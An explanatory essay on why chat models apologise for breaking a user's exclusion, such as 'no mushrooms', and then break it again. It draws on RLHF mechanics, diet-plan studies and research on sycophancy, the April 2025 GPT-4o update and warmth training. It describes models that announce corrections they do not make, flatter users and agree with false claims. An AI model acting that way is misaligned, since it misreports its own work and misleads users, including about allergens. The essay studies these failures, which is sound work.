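# Why polite chat models apologise and then repeat what the user asked them to leave out

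## The failure and the terms needed to describe it

A chat model is a computer program that answers typed requests in ordinary language; ChatGPT is the best-known example. When a user asks a chat model to leave something out, it sometimes includes the item anyway, apologises politely when the user complains, and then includes the item again in its next answer. One explanation is that companies train these models to be agreeable, and that this agreeableness overrides the instruction. Judging this explanation requires knowing how chat models come to apologise and what else might make them repeat the item.

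In this invented exchange, a user asks for a seven-day diet plan and adds, "No mushrooms and no nuts, please." The model writes a plan with cream of mushroom soup on Thursday. The user points out the soup, and the model replies, "You're right, Thursday's soup contains mushrooms, and you asked me to leave them out. I'm sorry about that. I'll make sure the new plan has no mushrooms or nuts in it." It then writes a complete new plan with mushroom risotto for dinner on Thursday.

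"No mushrooms" is an exclusion, an instruction to leave something out of the output. Research papers tend to call this a negative constraint. The exclusion applies to the food and only indirectly to the word. A porcini sauce breaks it even if the word "mushroom" never appears, while "stroganoff without the mushrooms" follows it. "No nuts" is vaguer because the user may or may not mean to exclude peanuts, but the risotto clearly breaks "no mushrooms".

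The model's second reply has four parts: an acknowledgement that correctly restates both the fault and the exclusion, an apology ("I'm sorry about that"), a promise about the new plan, and the content, which is the seven days of meals. Only the content answers the request. The three sentences before it are politeness, meaning wording that protects the user's feelings and standing, and they can be faultless while the content is wrong.

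Apologies of this kind are common enough that *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study of undergraduates, has a separate category for them. One of its examples is "I apologize for the error in my previous response. Here is an amended version." In another, ChatGPT apologises for an oversight, tells the student that he or she is correct, and gives the mean of some scores as about 12.167 instead of 11. The content did change in that case, so a reader can tell little from an apology alone about whether a correction follows. Some apologies don't announce a correction at all. *Beyond Bullshit* describes an exchange in which the search company DuckDuckGo's chatbot declined to provide links to its sources, declined again when the user asked why, and closed both replies with the same apology. That user could tell that the request had been refused. In the mushroom case, the reply announces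 a correction but leaves the fault in place. The term for this is an apology without correction.

### How a chat model is made

Every chat model starts as a base model, a neural network that has learned from a very large collection of text to predict the next token but has not been trained as an assistant. A token is a word or a piece of a word. A base model continues whatever text it receives. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a base model may follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because quiz questions tend to appear in groups. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes real output from the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, the model supplied George W. Bush and then continued with text about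 the governor of Florida, an executive order and the weekday on which 2009 began.

Given the diet-plan request, a base model might write a plan, or a second request from another member of the same imaginary web forum. It would apologise wherever an apology was likely to come next in such a text. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the difficulty as a mismatch of objectives, because predicting the next token of a web page is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. OpenAI released the paper's model, InstructGPT, in the same year as ChatGPT, and current practice still follows the outline of the paper's recipe for getting from the first task to the second.

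The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train the base model to imitate example replies. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations of good answers, and trained the model on them using some 13,000 prompts. The model is still learning to predict the next word, but from very different text. Lambert notes that developers usually count only the words of the reply towards the training signal, so the model learns to write answers and not users' questions. It also learns manner as well as format, and Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, lists an appropriate tone among the things it learns. If the example replies to complaints open with an apology, the model will presumably learn to open that way too.

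Next, contractors ranked several replies to each prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, called a reward model, on these rankings (33,000 prompts in this case). Given a prompt and a reply, a reward model produces a number that predicts how much human raters would like the reply. In the standard design, the number covers the whole reply. A rater who compares two answers to the mushroom complaint considers the tone and Thursday's menu together, and the reward model has to combine both into one number.

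In the last step, the chat model writes replies to a further set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the chat model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers usually add a penalty that keeps the model from drifting too far from its starting point. The whole procedure, from the human comparisons to the final adjustment, is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Lambert credits it with the "reliable, warm, and engaging" answers that users now expect, and Verma says that training on preferences made chat assistants helpful and polite. Warmth here means the degree to which wording signals friendliness and good intent. Verma also warns that the reward model can mistakenly give high scores to flattery and padding.

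Developers have since varied this sequence. Some use direct preference optimisation, which, as Barolo explains, skips the reward model and adjusts the chat model directly from the comparisons. Others keep a separate reward model. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, takes its prompts from a public preference dataset but does not use its human verdicts. Instead, an existing reward model scores each new reply, and a length penalty lowers the scores of long replies. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that production teams usually repeat the steps, because they keep updating the preference data, safety policies and reward models.

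Many developers also add a newer stage in which a program checks the answer, for instance by comparing a mathematical result with the known one. Exclusions seem suited to this because a program can search a diet plan for the word "mushroom", but that search would miss the porcini sauce. As Verma cautions about such checks, a program is not swayed by flattery, but it may test a proxy for what the user wanted, and the model will then learn to satisfy the proxy.

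Outsiders can rarely tell which of these stages gave a particular commercial model its habit of apologising, because the companies behind the leading models do not fully disclose how they trained them. Some research models are more open. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, released the training data and saved copies of the model from every stage of development, so anyone can give the same complaint to the base model and its later versions.

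### What the model reads when it writes the second reply

After training, a company can still influence a chat model through a system prompt, which is text placed before the conversation that sets the model's role, rules and tone. The user normally does not see it. In Lambert's example, the prompt tells the model that it is a friendly chatbot who always answers in the style of a pirate. The operator of a diet app might write that the assistant should be warm and should apologise whenever a customer reports a problem. This instruction does not change the trained network and affects the replies only because it is part of the model's input.

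The context is everything the model reads when it writes its next word. For the second reply in the mushroom exchange, the context holds the system prompt, the original request, the first plan with its soup, and the complaint. Special markers show which words belong to the company, the user and the model, and a last marker opens the model's turn. The model then writes its reply one token (roughly a word) at a time. *Large Language Models* (Türkoğlu, 2026) describes this loop, in which the model adds a token and then uses the lengthened text to predict the next one. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one, usually with some randomness. The same complaint can therefore produce a different Thursday meal on a second try.

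This rules out the explanation that the exclusion has dropped out of the model's context. The amount of context a model can take in is limited, but the limit is large. Barolo gives 400,000 tokens for OpenAI's GPT-5, a 2025 model, and two weekly menus and a complaint are far shorter than that. The words "no mushrooms" and the mushroom soup are both still in the context when the model writes "risotto".

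When the model reaches Thursday in the new plan, the context also contains its own acknowledgement, apology and promise. The model wrote the promise before any of the visible plan, and the basic loop has no separate step to compare the two. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before the visible answer, so they can draft a menu there and check it against the request. But they produce those steps word by word too, and may not include a check.

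A chat model's promise to do better has no effect outside the conversation, because a new conversation starts without that text. AI Weirdness' *ChatGPT will apologize for anything* describes getting ChatGPT to apologise for advice about planting radishes that it had never given. ChatGPT explained the reasoning behind the imaginary advice and promised to do better with radishes in future. The blogger concludes that chatbot apologies are meaningless and that the model is just continuing an improvised scene. This is slightly too strong within a single conversation, where the promise stays in the context and may affect the words that follow, for better or worse.

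### The claim in four premises

The claim that politeness overrides the instruction packs several statements into one. Taken apart, it needs four premises:

1. Training or a system prompt makes the model produce courteous acknowledgements.
2. The model can produce the acknowledgement without fixing the content.
3. The pull towards courtesy makes the fix less likely.
4. The model was able to comply with the exclusion.

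The first two premises could both be true even if politeness were harmless. A model might handle exclusions badly for reasons unrelated to tone, and also have learned to apologise when a user complains. It would produce the mushroom exchange word for word, and a blunter version of the same model would suggest the same risotto without apologising. The claim therefore depends on the third and fourth premises, and no single conversation can establish either of them.

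The third premise is the comparative claim that the model would have been more likely to drop the mushrooms if the pull towards courtesy had been weaker. Testing it means varying that pull while holding the request and the model's other properties as steady as possible. The pull could cause the failure at two different times. During training, raters or a reward model might score a gracious reply so highly that the model gains little by also getting the menu right. During the conversation, a system prompt that insists on warmth, or the apology the model has just written, might shift the probabilities for the plan that follows. Evidence for one route is not automatically evidence for the other, and deleting "be warm" from a system prompt does not undo the effects of training.

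The word "overrides" depends on the fourth premise, because courtesy can override a request only if the request would otherwise have had an effect. The software picks words partly by chance, so the ability to comply is a matter of degree. If a model keeps mushrooms out of 95 plans in 100 when the request stands alone, it can comply for practical purposes, and a much lower rate after a complaint would need explaining. If it keeps them out of only 5 in 100 whatever the tone of the conversation, politeness has little to override.

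Everyday reports of the failure usually leave open whether the assistant could have done what it was asked. *Does your AI assistant annoy you daily?*, a newspaper column in Mint, describes a man who spent most of two days trying to get a chat assistant to transcribe a recording of a meeting. The assistant apologised profusely, told him he was absolutely right and assured him that it was now fixing things, but did not produce a transcript. He then gave the recording to a different assistant, which finished in five minutes. This shows that some assistant could do the job, but not whether the first one could.

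## Excluded foods in generated diet plans

Nutrition researchers have asked chat models for diet plans that exclude certain foods and checked the results. Niszczota and Rybicka (2023) ran an early test that later nutrition papers still cite, in *The credibility of dietary advice formulated by ChatGPT*. They had ChatGPT write 56 "robo-diets" for hypothetical people with food allergies. The exclusions covered 14 allergens: cereals containing gluten, eggs, fish, crustaceans, molluscs, peanuts, soybeans, milk, nuts, celery, mustard, sesame, sulphites and lupin (a legume that some bakers use as flour). The researchers used four levels of restriction. At the baseline they asked only for a suitable diet, and in the more demanding requests they described someone who reacts to two allergens or who wants a low-calorie diet.

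Fox News reported that the researchers entered the prompts on 28 January 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, and that a dietitian then assessed the answers. The main criterion was whether the plan left out the allergen. Niszczota told the broadcaster that four of the 56 plans (7.1%) failed to do so, including almond milk in diets that were meant to exclude nuts. Medical Xpress (2023) mentions only one unsafe plan, but only in a passing summary, so the lead author's count is the better one to use.

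The errors behind the 7.1% average were probably concentrated in the nut-free plans. Fourteen allergens at four levels make 56, which suggests that the researchers requested one plan per allergen at each level. Nuts would then have been the main exclusion in only four plans, and ChatGPT may have got all four wrong while keeping every other allergen out. Some requests named two allergens, so the exact split is uncertain, but a user who avoids almonds probably faces an error rate much higher than 7.1%, and one who avoids celery probably faces a lower rate.

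ChatGPT's more common mistakes in the study were in portions and calories. The figures are now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI had already updated ChatGPT seven times when Fox News published its report, and has since replaced the underlying model more than once.

### How an excluded food gets into a plan

An excluded food can appear in a plan under its own name, as mushrooms do in mushroom risotto. It can also be an unnamed ingredient in another food. Pesto usually contains pine nuts or cashews, so a nut-free plan that includes pesto pasta breaks the exclusion even though the menu doesn't mention nuts. The model may also offer a substitute that it wrongly treats as safe, such as spelt bread, which is made from a kind of wheat, in a gluten-free plan.

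Missing knowledge can explain the pesto and the spelt bread. A cook who doesn't know that pesto usually contains nuts might serve it to a guest with a nut allergy while trying to respect the allergy, and a model with the same gap could make the same mistake. Missing knowledge can't explain the mushroom risotto, because the name of the dish includes the excluded ingredient. Politeness is one possible explanation for that error. The pesto and the spelt bread don't prove a gap in knowledge either, since a model might be able to list their ingredients correctly and still put them on the menu. Checking for a gap requires asking the model about the ingredients separately.

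Almond milk is hard to classify because its name includes a nut, but allergy advice usually presents it as a safe replacement. Allergy & Asthma Network's *Safe Food Substitutions for Top 9 Food Allergens* lists it first among the alternatives for people who are allergic to cow's milk. Training data with a lot of advice like this probably contains far more recommendations of almond milk for people with allergies than warnings against it. ChatGPT may therefore have treated almond milk as an allergy-friendly food and not applied the nut exclusion to it. So even the four failures of 2023 are not clear examples of the risotto kind.

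Models have more chance to err through ignorance with medical diets, because the user often names a disease and the model has to work out which foods to leave out. *Med-Diet*, an evaluation of a nutrition system for people with chronic diseases, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested kelp soup, which is high in iodine, for patients with an overactive thyroid. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B included purine-rich seafood in plans for gout patients. The paper describes such suggestions as occurring "occasionally" but gives no rate. It also cites an earlier study of haemodialysis menus, in which high-potassium fruit made up as much as 28% of a day's plan, compared with a guideline limit of under 10%.

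Inverse describes another early test in which ChatGPT correctly advised people on dialysis to cut down on potassium and phosphorus, then included spinach and avocado when asked for a week's menu. As in the diet-plan failure, the model stated a rule and then broke it. But this rule named nutrients, and the model may not have connected spinach with potassium when filling in the menu, a step that a rule like "no mushrooms" doesn't require.

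### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The closest thing to a recent violation rate comes from Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ShanLiangRen*. They built a meal-planning program for the Chinese app WeChat and compared it with general-purpose chat models on 300 planning cases, which included forbidden ingredients, dietary preferences and nutrition goals. A nutritionist with a doctorate checked the plans by hand. GPT-5.4 and Doubao-seed 2.0 each met 87.5% of the users' hard constraints, the requirements a plan had to satisfy without exception, and so broke one in eight. Gemini-3 met 75.0% and broke one in four.

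These rates cover all the hard constraints, which included allergies and forbidden foods but also matters such as the number of dishes in a meal. A lunch with one dish too many could therefore lower the score just as a forbidden food could. The paper gives no breakdown, so it is unknown how many of the breaches were excluded foods, or how many of those appeared under their own names. The percentages are also all exact multiples of one eighth, which would be a surprising coincidence if the researchers had counted hundreds of varied constraints one by one. The scale may be coarser than the sample of 300 suggests. The results do strongly suggest that chat models were still breaking firm dietary requirements at the time of GPT-5.4.

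Xie and colleagues' program met all the hard constraints. It also uses GPT-5.4, but it removes forbidden ingredients from its recipe library before the model composes anything.

Counting only forbidden foods can also make a model look better than it is. *CL-bench* (2026), a test of how well models use information in their context, includes a case in which the system prompt made GPT-5.2 a recipe assistant and told it never to include peanuts or dairy. When the user asked for oxtail mac and cheese, GPT-5.2 left out dairy but did not produce a valid dairy-free recipe. The reply would still have passed a check for forbidden ingredients. This is a single case, but a violation rate means little unless researchers also report how many of the plans were complete.

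Much of the clinical work measures nutrients instead of excluded foods. In *Nutritional Accuracy and Clinical Applicability of Large Language Model-Generated Therapeutic Diet Plans*, Kulu, Süzen and colleagues (2026) collected 48 one-day plans from ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for simulated patients with phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder in which the body can't properly break down phenylalanine, a component of protein. Such patients need some phenylalanine but must not eat too much of it. The most frequent deviation was too strict a diet, with 36 plans containing less phenylalanine than prescribed. Three dietitians also rated the choice of foods on a five-point scale, but these ratings don't show how many plans contained a food that the patient had to avoid.

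*Nutrient Calculation Accuracy, Expert-Rated Clinical Appropriateness and Safety Indicators, and Reproducibility* tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash and counted safety problems in their diet plans. Gemini had the most, including too little energy, unclear portions and a claim to treat or cure a disease. A plan could avoid all of these problems and still contain a food the user had ruled out.

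Computer scientists have also studied recipes under restrictions, though mostly with small models or on related tasks. *KERL* (2025) describes a recipe recommender built on a model with only 3.8 billion parameters. It scored well on most types of recipe but less well on dairy-free and gluten-free ones, which are defined by what they leave out. *Fine-tuning Language Models for Recipe Generation* (2025) had a second language model mark recipes from one to five on whether they replaced an allergen correctly. The average mark doesn't show how many recipes were unsafe. *FAM-Bench* (2026) contains 2,500 questions about which dishes suit each of 13 medical conditions. These questions test the knowledge a model would need to avoid the pesto error, but they don't require it to write a plan.

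None of these evaluations gives a separate violation rate for vegan or gluten-free plans from a recent chat model, and none covers the strongest models available in October 2026.

### What a violation rate has to be compared with

A model that ignored the words "no lupin" would still nearly always produce a plan without it, because few menus contain lupin. It would be less likely to leave out garlic by accident. Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, asked the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 what it would put into 100 dishes from many cuisines, without telling it to avoid anything. Only 4% of the answers contained none of the five ingredients he studied, which were garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce and sugar.

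Agarwal then trained the model to avoid the five ingredients, and the share of clean answers rose to about 90%. No user ever stated the ban, so this result doesn't measure how well models obey an exclusion. The more relevant figure here is the 4% of answers that were clean before training, which shows how often common ingredients appear by default. A model that left garlic out of nine plans in ten when asked would clearly be responding to the request, though a user with a garlic allergy would find that rate unacceptable. The same rate for lupin, which few plans would include anyway, would suggest that the request had made matters worse.

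Agarwal counted violations with a program that searched the text for ingredient names, so his figures mainly cover foods that appear under their own names. The dietitian in the robo-diet study and the nutritionist who worked with Xie and colleagues could also have noticed hidden ingredients and bad substitutes, but the published totals do not separate these from excluded foods listed by name.

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *From plausible menus to trustworthy nutrition*, propose a better design. A researcher would write pairs of user profiles that differ in one respect, such as an allergy, and run each profile several times in separate sessions. If the plans differ more between the two profiles than between runs of the same profile, the allergy has had an effect. They also want a single credible and severe failure to trigger an investigation, even if the average result is good. For the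 mushroom case, a researcher would request many plans with and without the words "no mushrooms". Xu and colleagues propose a framework but do not report such a test.

### Plans after a complaint

None of these studies recorded whether a model apologised. The robo-diet researchers did not reply to ChatGPT after it produced a plan, so there was no apology to record. Niszczota pointed out that real conversations consist of several prompts and responses, and that further dialogue might change the result. Kulu and colleagues opened a new chat for every request and took one answer. The WeChat program lets users comment on a plan and ask for changes, but Xie and colleagues evaluated only the plans' contents and how long they took to produce.

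*I Asked ChatGPT To Make My Meal Plan For The Week* (Boufounos, 2024), an article on the wellness site mindbodygreen, gives an anecdote involving repeated complaints. Boufounos, a nutritionist, wanted meals for two active adults and a toddler. She told ChatGPT which foods to avoid because of allergies, but it "kept including them in the meal plan", and she had to keep repeating the same prompts. After 90 minutes she had a five-day plan that did not impress her. The article is dated October 2024 but describes ChatGPT as one year old, so she may well have run the experiment several months earlier.

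As in the mushroom exchange, the excluded foods returned after Boufounos had corrected the model. She does not mention an apology. Her account also leaves out most of the information needed to explain why the foods returned. She does not name the allergies or the version of ChatGPT, and she prints only her opening request and the final plan. That plan includes trail mix, nut butter and almond milk, which may or may not have been a problem for her family. On two mornings it gives her husband scrambled eggs and her something else, so it seems to reflect at least some personal requirements.

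## How training makes a model polite and what that does to its answers

Developers can teach a model to apologise without teaching it anything about the fault. A team at Facebook did this deliberately in *SaFeRDialogues* (Ung, Xu and Boureau, 2021). Chatbots at the time often made offensive remarks, and when someone objected, they tended to argue back or ignore the objection. The team set out to build one that would accept such criticism gracefully.

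Researchers paid crowdworkers to write objections to offensive remarks, and paid others to write polite replies that accepted the objections. They then fine-tuned a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters on about 6,300 of these dialogues, mixing in ordinary small talk so that it would not apologise constantly. The chatbot apologised in 19.2% of its replies to objections before this training and in about 90% afterwards. Five stock replies made up 85% of the apologies, and the most common one ended with "thanks for letting me know, I will reflect on that".

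The training could make the chatbot apologise even when nobody had complained. In one version, the small talk came with personas (short descriptions of the speakers) but the apology dialogues did not. That model said "sorry" in 25% of its ordinary replies, and only 40% of those replies suited the context. The main version, trained without personas, used the word in about 6% of ordinary replies, hardly more than before, and mostly to express sympathy. It was still easy to get a misplaced apology from it. When a user said it was sexist that women had once been unable to vote, the chatbot apologised as if the user had criticised its own remark.

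Ung and colleagues retrained the chatbot to apologise for its offensive remarks but did not try to stop it from making them. They acknowledge that it would keep making them even after promising to reflect. Evaluators still picked the retrained chatbot over the original 83% of the time when asked which of two replies would lead to a more civil conversation. A few thousand examples were therefore enough to teach the chatbot to respond courteously without changing how it behaved later. The experiment gives no reason to think that apologising made the offensive remarks more frequent, since the original chatbot made them too.

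### What a single score rewards

Today's assistants also learn their tone from human comparisons of answers. A single score covers both tone and content, so a simple calculation shows what can happen to the content when raters pay more attention to the tone.

The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two replies, then

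P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Two replies with equal scores each win half of their comparisons. A reply that scores one point more wins 73% of the time, and one that scores three points more wins 95%. Developers use the formula in reverse by recording which replies the raters choose and then looking for scores that would predict those choices. If raters choose A with probability p, the gap between the scores is ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds.

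Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the last stage of RLHF, including the penalty for drifting from the starting model, as a single objective. Training maximises

average score − β × KL(trained model ‖ starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. β sets the price of moving. (Shapira and colleagues use the letter β for the inverse of this quantity, so a larger β in their paper means stronger training.) The ideal solution takes each reply's original probability, multiplies it by exp(score / β), and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The rescaling is the same for every reply to a given prompt, so it cancels out when one compares two replies:

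new odds of A over B = old odds × exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β).

A small gap in score between two replies can have a large effect on how often the model gives each one. The gap is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the first reply to the second. With β = 0.1, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the first reply rather than the second by the raters' odds to the tenth power.

Suppose that three replies to the mushroom complaint are possible:

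- A apologises and includes mushrooms again.
- B is curt and leaves the mushrooms out.
- C apologises and leaves the mushrooms out.

A rater spots the mushrooms in A with probability q. Raters who miss them choose A over B 80% of the time, because A is more pleasant, while raters who spot them choose A only 5% of the time. Overall, A beats B with probability 0.8 − 0.75q. A and C are equally polite, so raters who miss the mushrooms choose between them at random, and raters who spot them choose C 95% of the time. C therefore beats A with probability 0.5 + 0.45q. All of these percentages are invented. With β = 0.1, they give the following results:

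| | Raters spot the mushrooms 2% of the time | Raters spot the mushrooms 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Raters choose A (polite, mushrooms) over B (curt, no mushrooms) | 78.5% | 57.5% |
| Raters choose C (polite, no mushrooms) over A (polite, mushrooms) | 50.9% | 63.5% |
| Training multiplies the odds of A over B by about | 420,000 | 20 |
| Training multiplies the odds of C over A by about | 1.4 | 250 |

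If the starting model wrote the three replies equally often and raters spotted the mushrooms 2% of the time, the trained model would write C 59% of the time, A 41% of the time and B almost never. With the same starting model and raters who spotted the mushrooms 30% of the time, the trained model would write C more than 99% of the time.

The training does not reward mushrooms in either column, since C has the highest score in both. But raters who seldom check the menu give a large reward for the apology and a very small one for leaving the mushrooms out. Training with these raters can even reduce compliance, from two times in three for the starting model to 59% of the time, because it removes the curt replies, which happened to comply. The outcome is worse if C is hard for the starting model to produce. If that model wrote A ten times as often as C, it would write A about 87% of the time after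 training with inattentive raters, and about 4% of the time after training with the more careful ones.

Real training does not reach this ideal solution. Shapira and colleagues assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation, so a figure like 420,000 shows how lopsided the pressure is but does not predict what a real model would do. They also show that the pressure has little effect on a model that almost always gives the same kind of reply. If a model keeps mushrooms out of nearly every plan before preference training, the training has few violations to promote, even if they are charming.

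Shapira and colleagues tested whether real reward models favour the wrong replies, using factual questions in which the user suggests a false answer. For each question they collected 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error, and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions, and the corrections scored higher on the rest. The researchers then had a chat model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement with the false answer on the questions where agreement had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

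This is a test of sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The complaint about the soup is different because the user is right, so the reply "You're right, Thursday's soup contains mushrooms" is both agreeable and true. Research on sycophancy is only indirectly relevant to the diet plan. It shows how far an agreeable manner makes up for faulty content in the scores that raters and reward models give.

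### How much raters reward an agreeable manner

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined whether raters preferred agreement in the helpfulness comparisons that the AI company Anthropic had published. They described each pair of replies by 23 features and estimated how well each feature predicted the raters' choice. All else equal, raters favoured the reply that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences, and this was consistently among the most predictive features.

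The effect looks weaker in a later analysis of the same Anthropic collection. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) also recorded whether the user's claim deserved agreement. In Anthropic's data, the preferred reply was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The rest were ties. The gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where the public compares models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where the user was right.

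When users made false moral or interpersonal claims, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one. So the preference for agreement depends greatly on who compares the replies and what the researchers ask of them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on these comparisons, so they did not measure how much of the preference a model would learn.

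For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, the researchers trained one copy of a small Llama model to display the value and another to display its opposite. During training, a language model scored replies against criteria written by another model, Claude Opus. The criteria for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Models trained to display the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of tests, compared with 36.9% for models trained to display the opposites. Supportiveness had the largest effect, about six percentage points. The researchers had picked these 20 values because they expected them to encourage sycophancy, and 20 values chosen at random gave mixed results. A developer who asks for "supportive" replies may therefore unintentionally get fewer corrections, but the effect was modest even with values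 selected to produce it.

People also seem to like the way models phrase things. In *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production*, Zhao and Hawkins (2025) had people and chat models write feedback on performances such as a piano piece. Evaluators preferred the models' feedback 66% of the time. The preference was strongest when the stated goal was to be informative, so gentleness alone can't explain it. In a multiple-choice version of the task, models sometimes chose softened wording where people who wanted to be informative chose "was bad".

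### Reward models that favour tone

A reward model can add biases that the raters did not have. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared four reward models with human judges and found that the models gave high scores to jargon and vague statements far more often than people preferred them. The models and the people had similar preferences for agreeable replies, so the models had apparently learned that bias from people.

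Newer reward models still have this problem. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports biases even in state-of-the-art ones, including a sensitivity to the writing style of particular families of chat models. Training a model on these biased scores can push it towards familiar phrasing instead of better answers. The bias is hard to remove because the signals for style and content are entangled.

Written principles do not necessarily solve this. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the researchers fitted a reward model that gives each trait of a reply its own visible weight. They based the weights on choices Google's Gemma model made when guided by Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. The constitution explicitly discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive. Because the weights are visible, a developer can adjust them.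 When the researchers increased the penalty on sycophancy, ratings of the same content depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it.

In the worked example, inattentive raters caused the problem. These findings suggest that careful raters may not be enough to prevent it, because the reward model can fail to reflect their judgement.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI has described how a preference for agreeable replies affected ChatGPT, which it said had 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, the company released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on 27 April to limit the damage and began restoring the previous version the next day.

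OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update it describes added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company called this an early assessment, and it reports no experiment that separates the effect of the new signal from the effects of the other changes, such as those to ChatGPT's memory.

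OpenAI's tests before the release had mostly looked good, and a small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and went ahead because of the users' reaction. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, conceded that trying to be useful or supportive can have unintended side effects.

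A thumbs-up applies to the whole reply, just as a rater's choice does. A user who has complained about mushrooms might click it after reading the apology but before reaching Thursday. That would mean a low q in the worked example. However, OpenAI's account covers flattery and bad advice but not broken instructions.

### Agreeableness before preference training

If human preferences were the main source of these habits, models should become much more sycophantic during preference training. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, using copies of Olmo 3 and two other small open models from every stage of training. Their three tests measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, how often it echoed the user's opinions, and how often it protected the user's self-image when giving personal advice.

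Most of the sycophancy appeared before preference training began. In all nine combinations of model and test, the score after supervised fine-tuning was at least 92% of the score after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine, by an average of 4.2 points. In the personal-advice test, the base models scored between 41% and 53%, and supervised fine-tuning raised them to between 75% and 84%. In the test with objections, however, all three base models gave up correct answers more often than their fine-tuned versions did.

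Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated a pattern inside each model that they had linked to sycophancy. The four highest-scoring datasets were supervised ones in every case. High-scoring examples tended to contain cheerful words such as "pleased" and "glad", while drier, more factual text scored low. This is a correlation, but it suggests that friendly wording and undue agreement may come from the same examples.

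The three models have between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. Much of the three models' supervised data came from bigger commercial models that had been through preference training, so human preferences could have influenced them indirectly. Even so, the results fit the Facebook experiment, in which example replies alone produced the apologies. Together, they suggest that RLHF is not the only thing that makes models agreeable.

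### Training models to sound warmer

None of this shows that a friendlier manner makes the content worse. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested that directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (*Nature*, April 2026). They trained a warmer copy of each of five existing chat models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) and gave both versions the same questions.

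The training data came from 3,667 replies in 1,617 real conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. The researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each reply in a warmer style, with more empathy, validation and informal language, and told it to preserve the exact meaning and factual accuracy. They compared a random sample of 50 rewrites with the originals. They used supervised fine-tuning to make each model imitate the warm replies. The fine-tuned models sounded warmer according to both an automatic measure and human ratings.

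The questions came from four existing tests: 500 each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) and MedQA (medicine), and a set of 125 about conspiracy theories and disinformation. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against human judgements.

Warm models made more mistakes than the original models on all four tests. Error rates increased by 8.6 percentage points on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers put the average increase at 7.43 points. The original models had error rates between 4% and 35%, and the average relative increase was about 60%.

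The researchers also extended the questions with sentences in which the user expressed feelings, described a relationship with the model, said how much was at stake, or suggested a wrong answer.

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.43 |
| The question and an emotion of any kind | 8.87 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
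| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.24 |
| The question and a false belief | 11 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In an example from the University of Oxford's press summary, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asked whether Hitler had escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm version invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believed in the escape.

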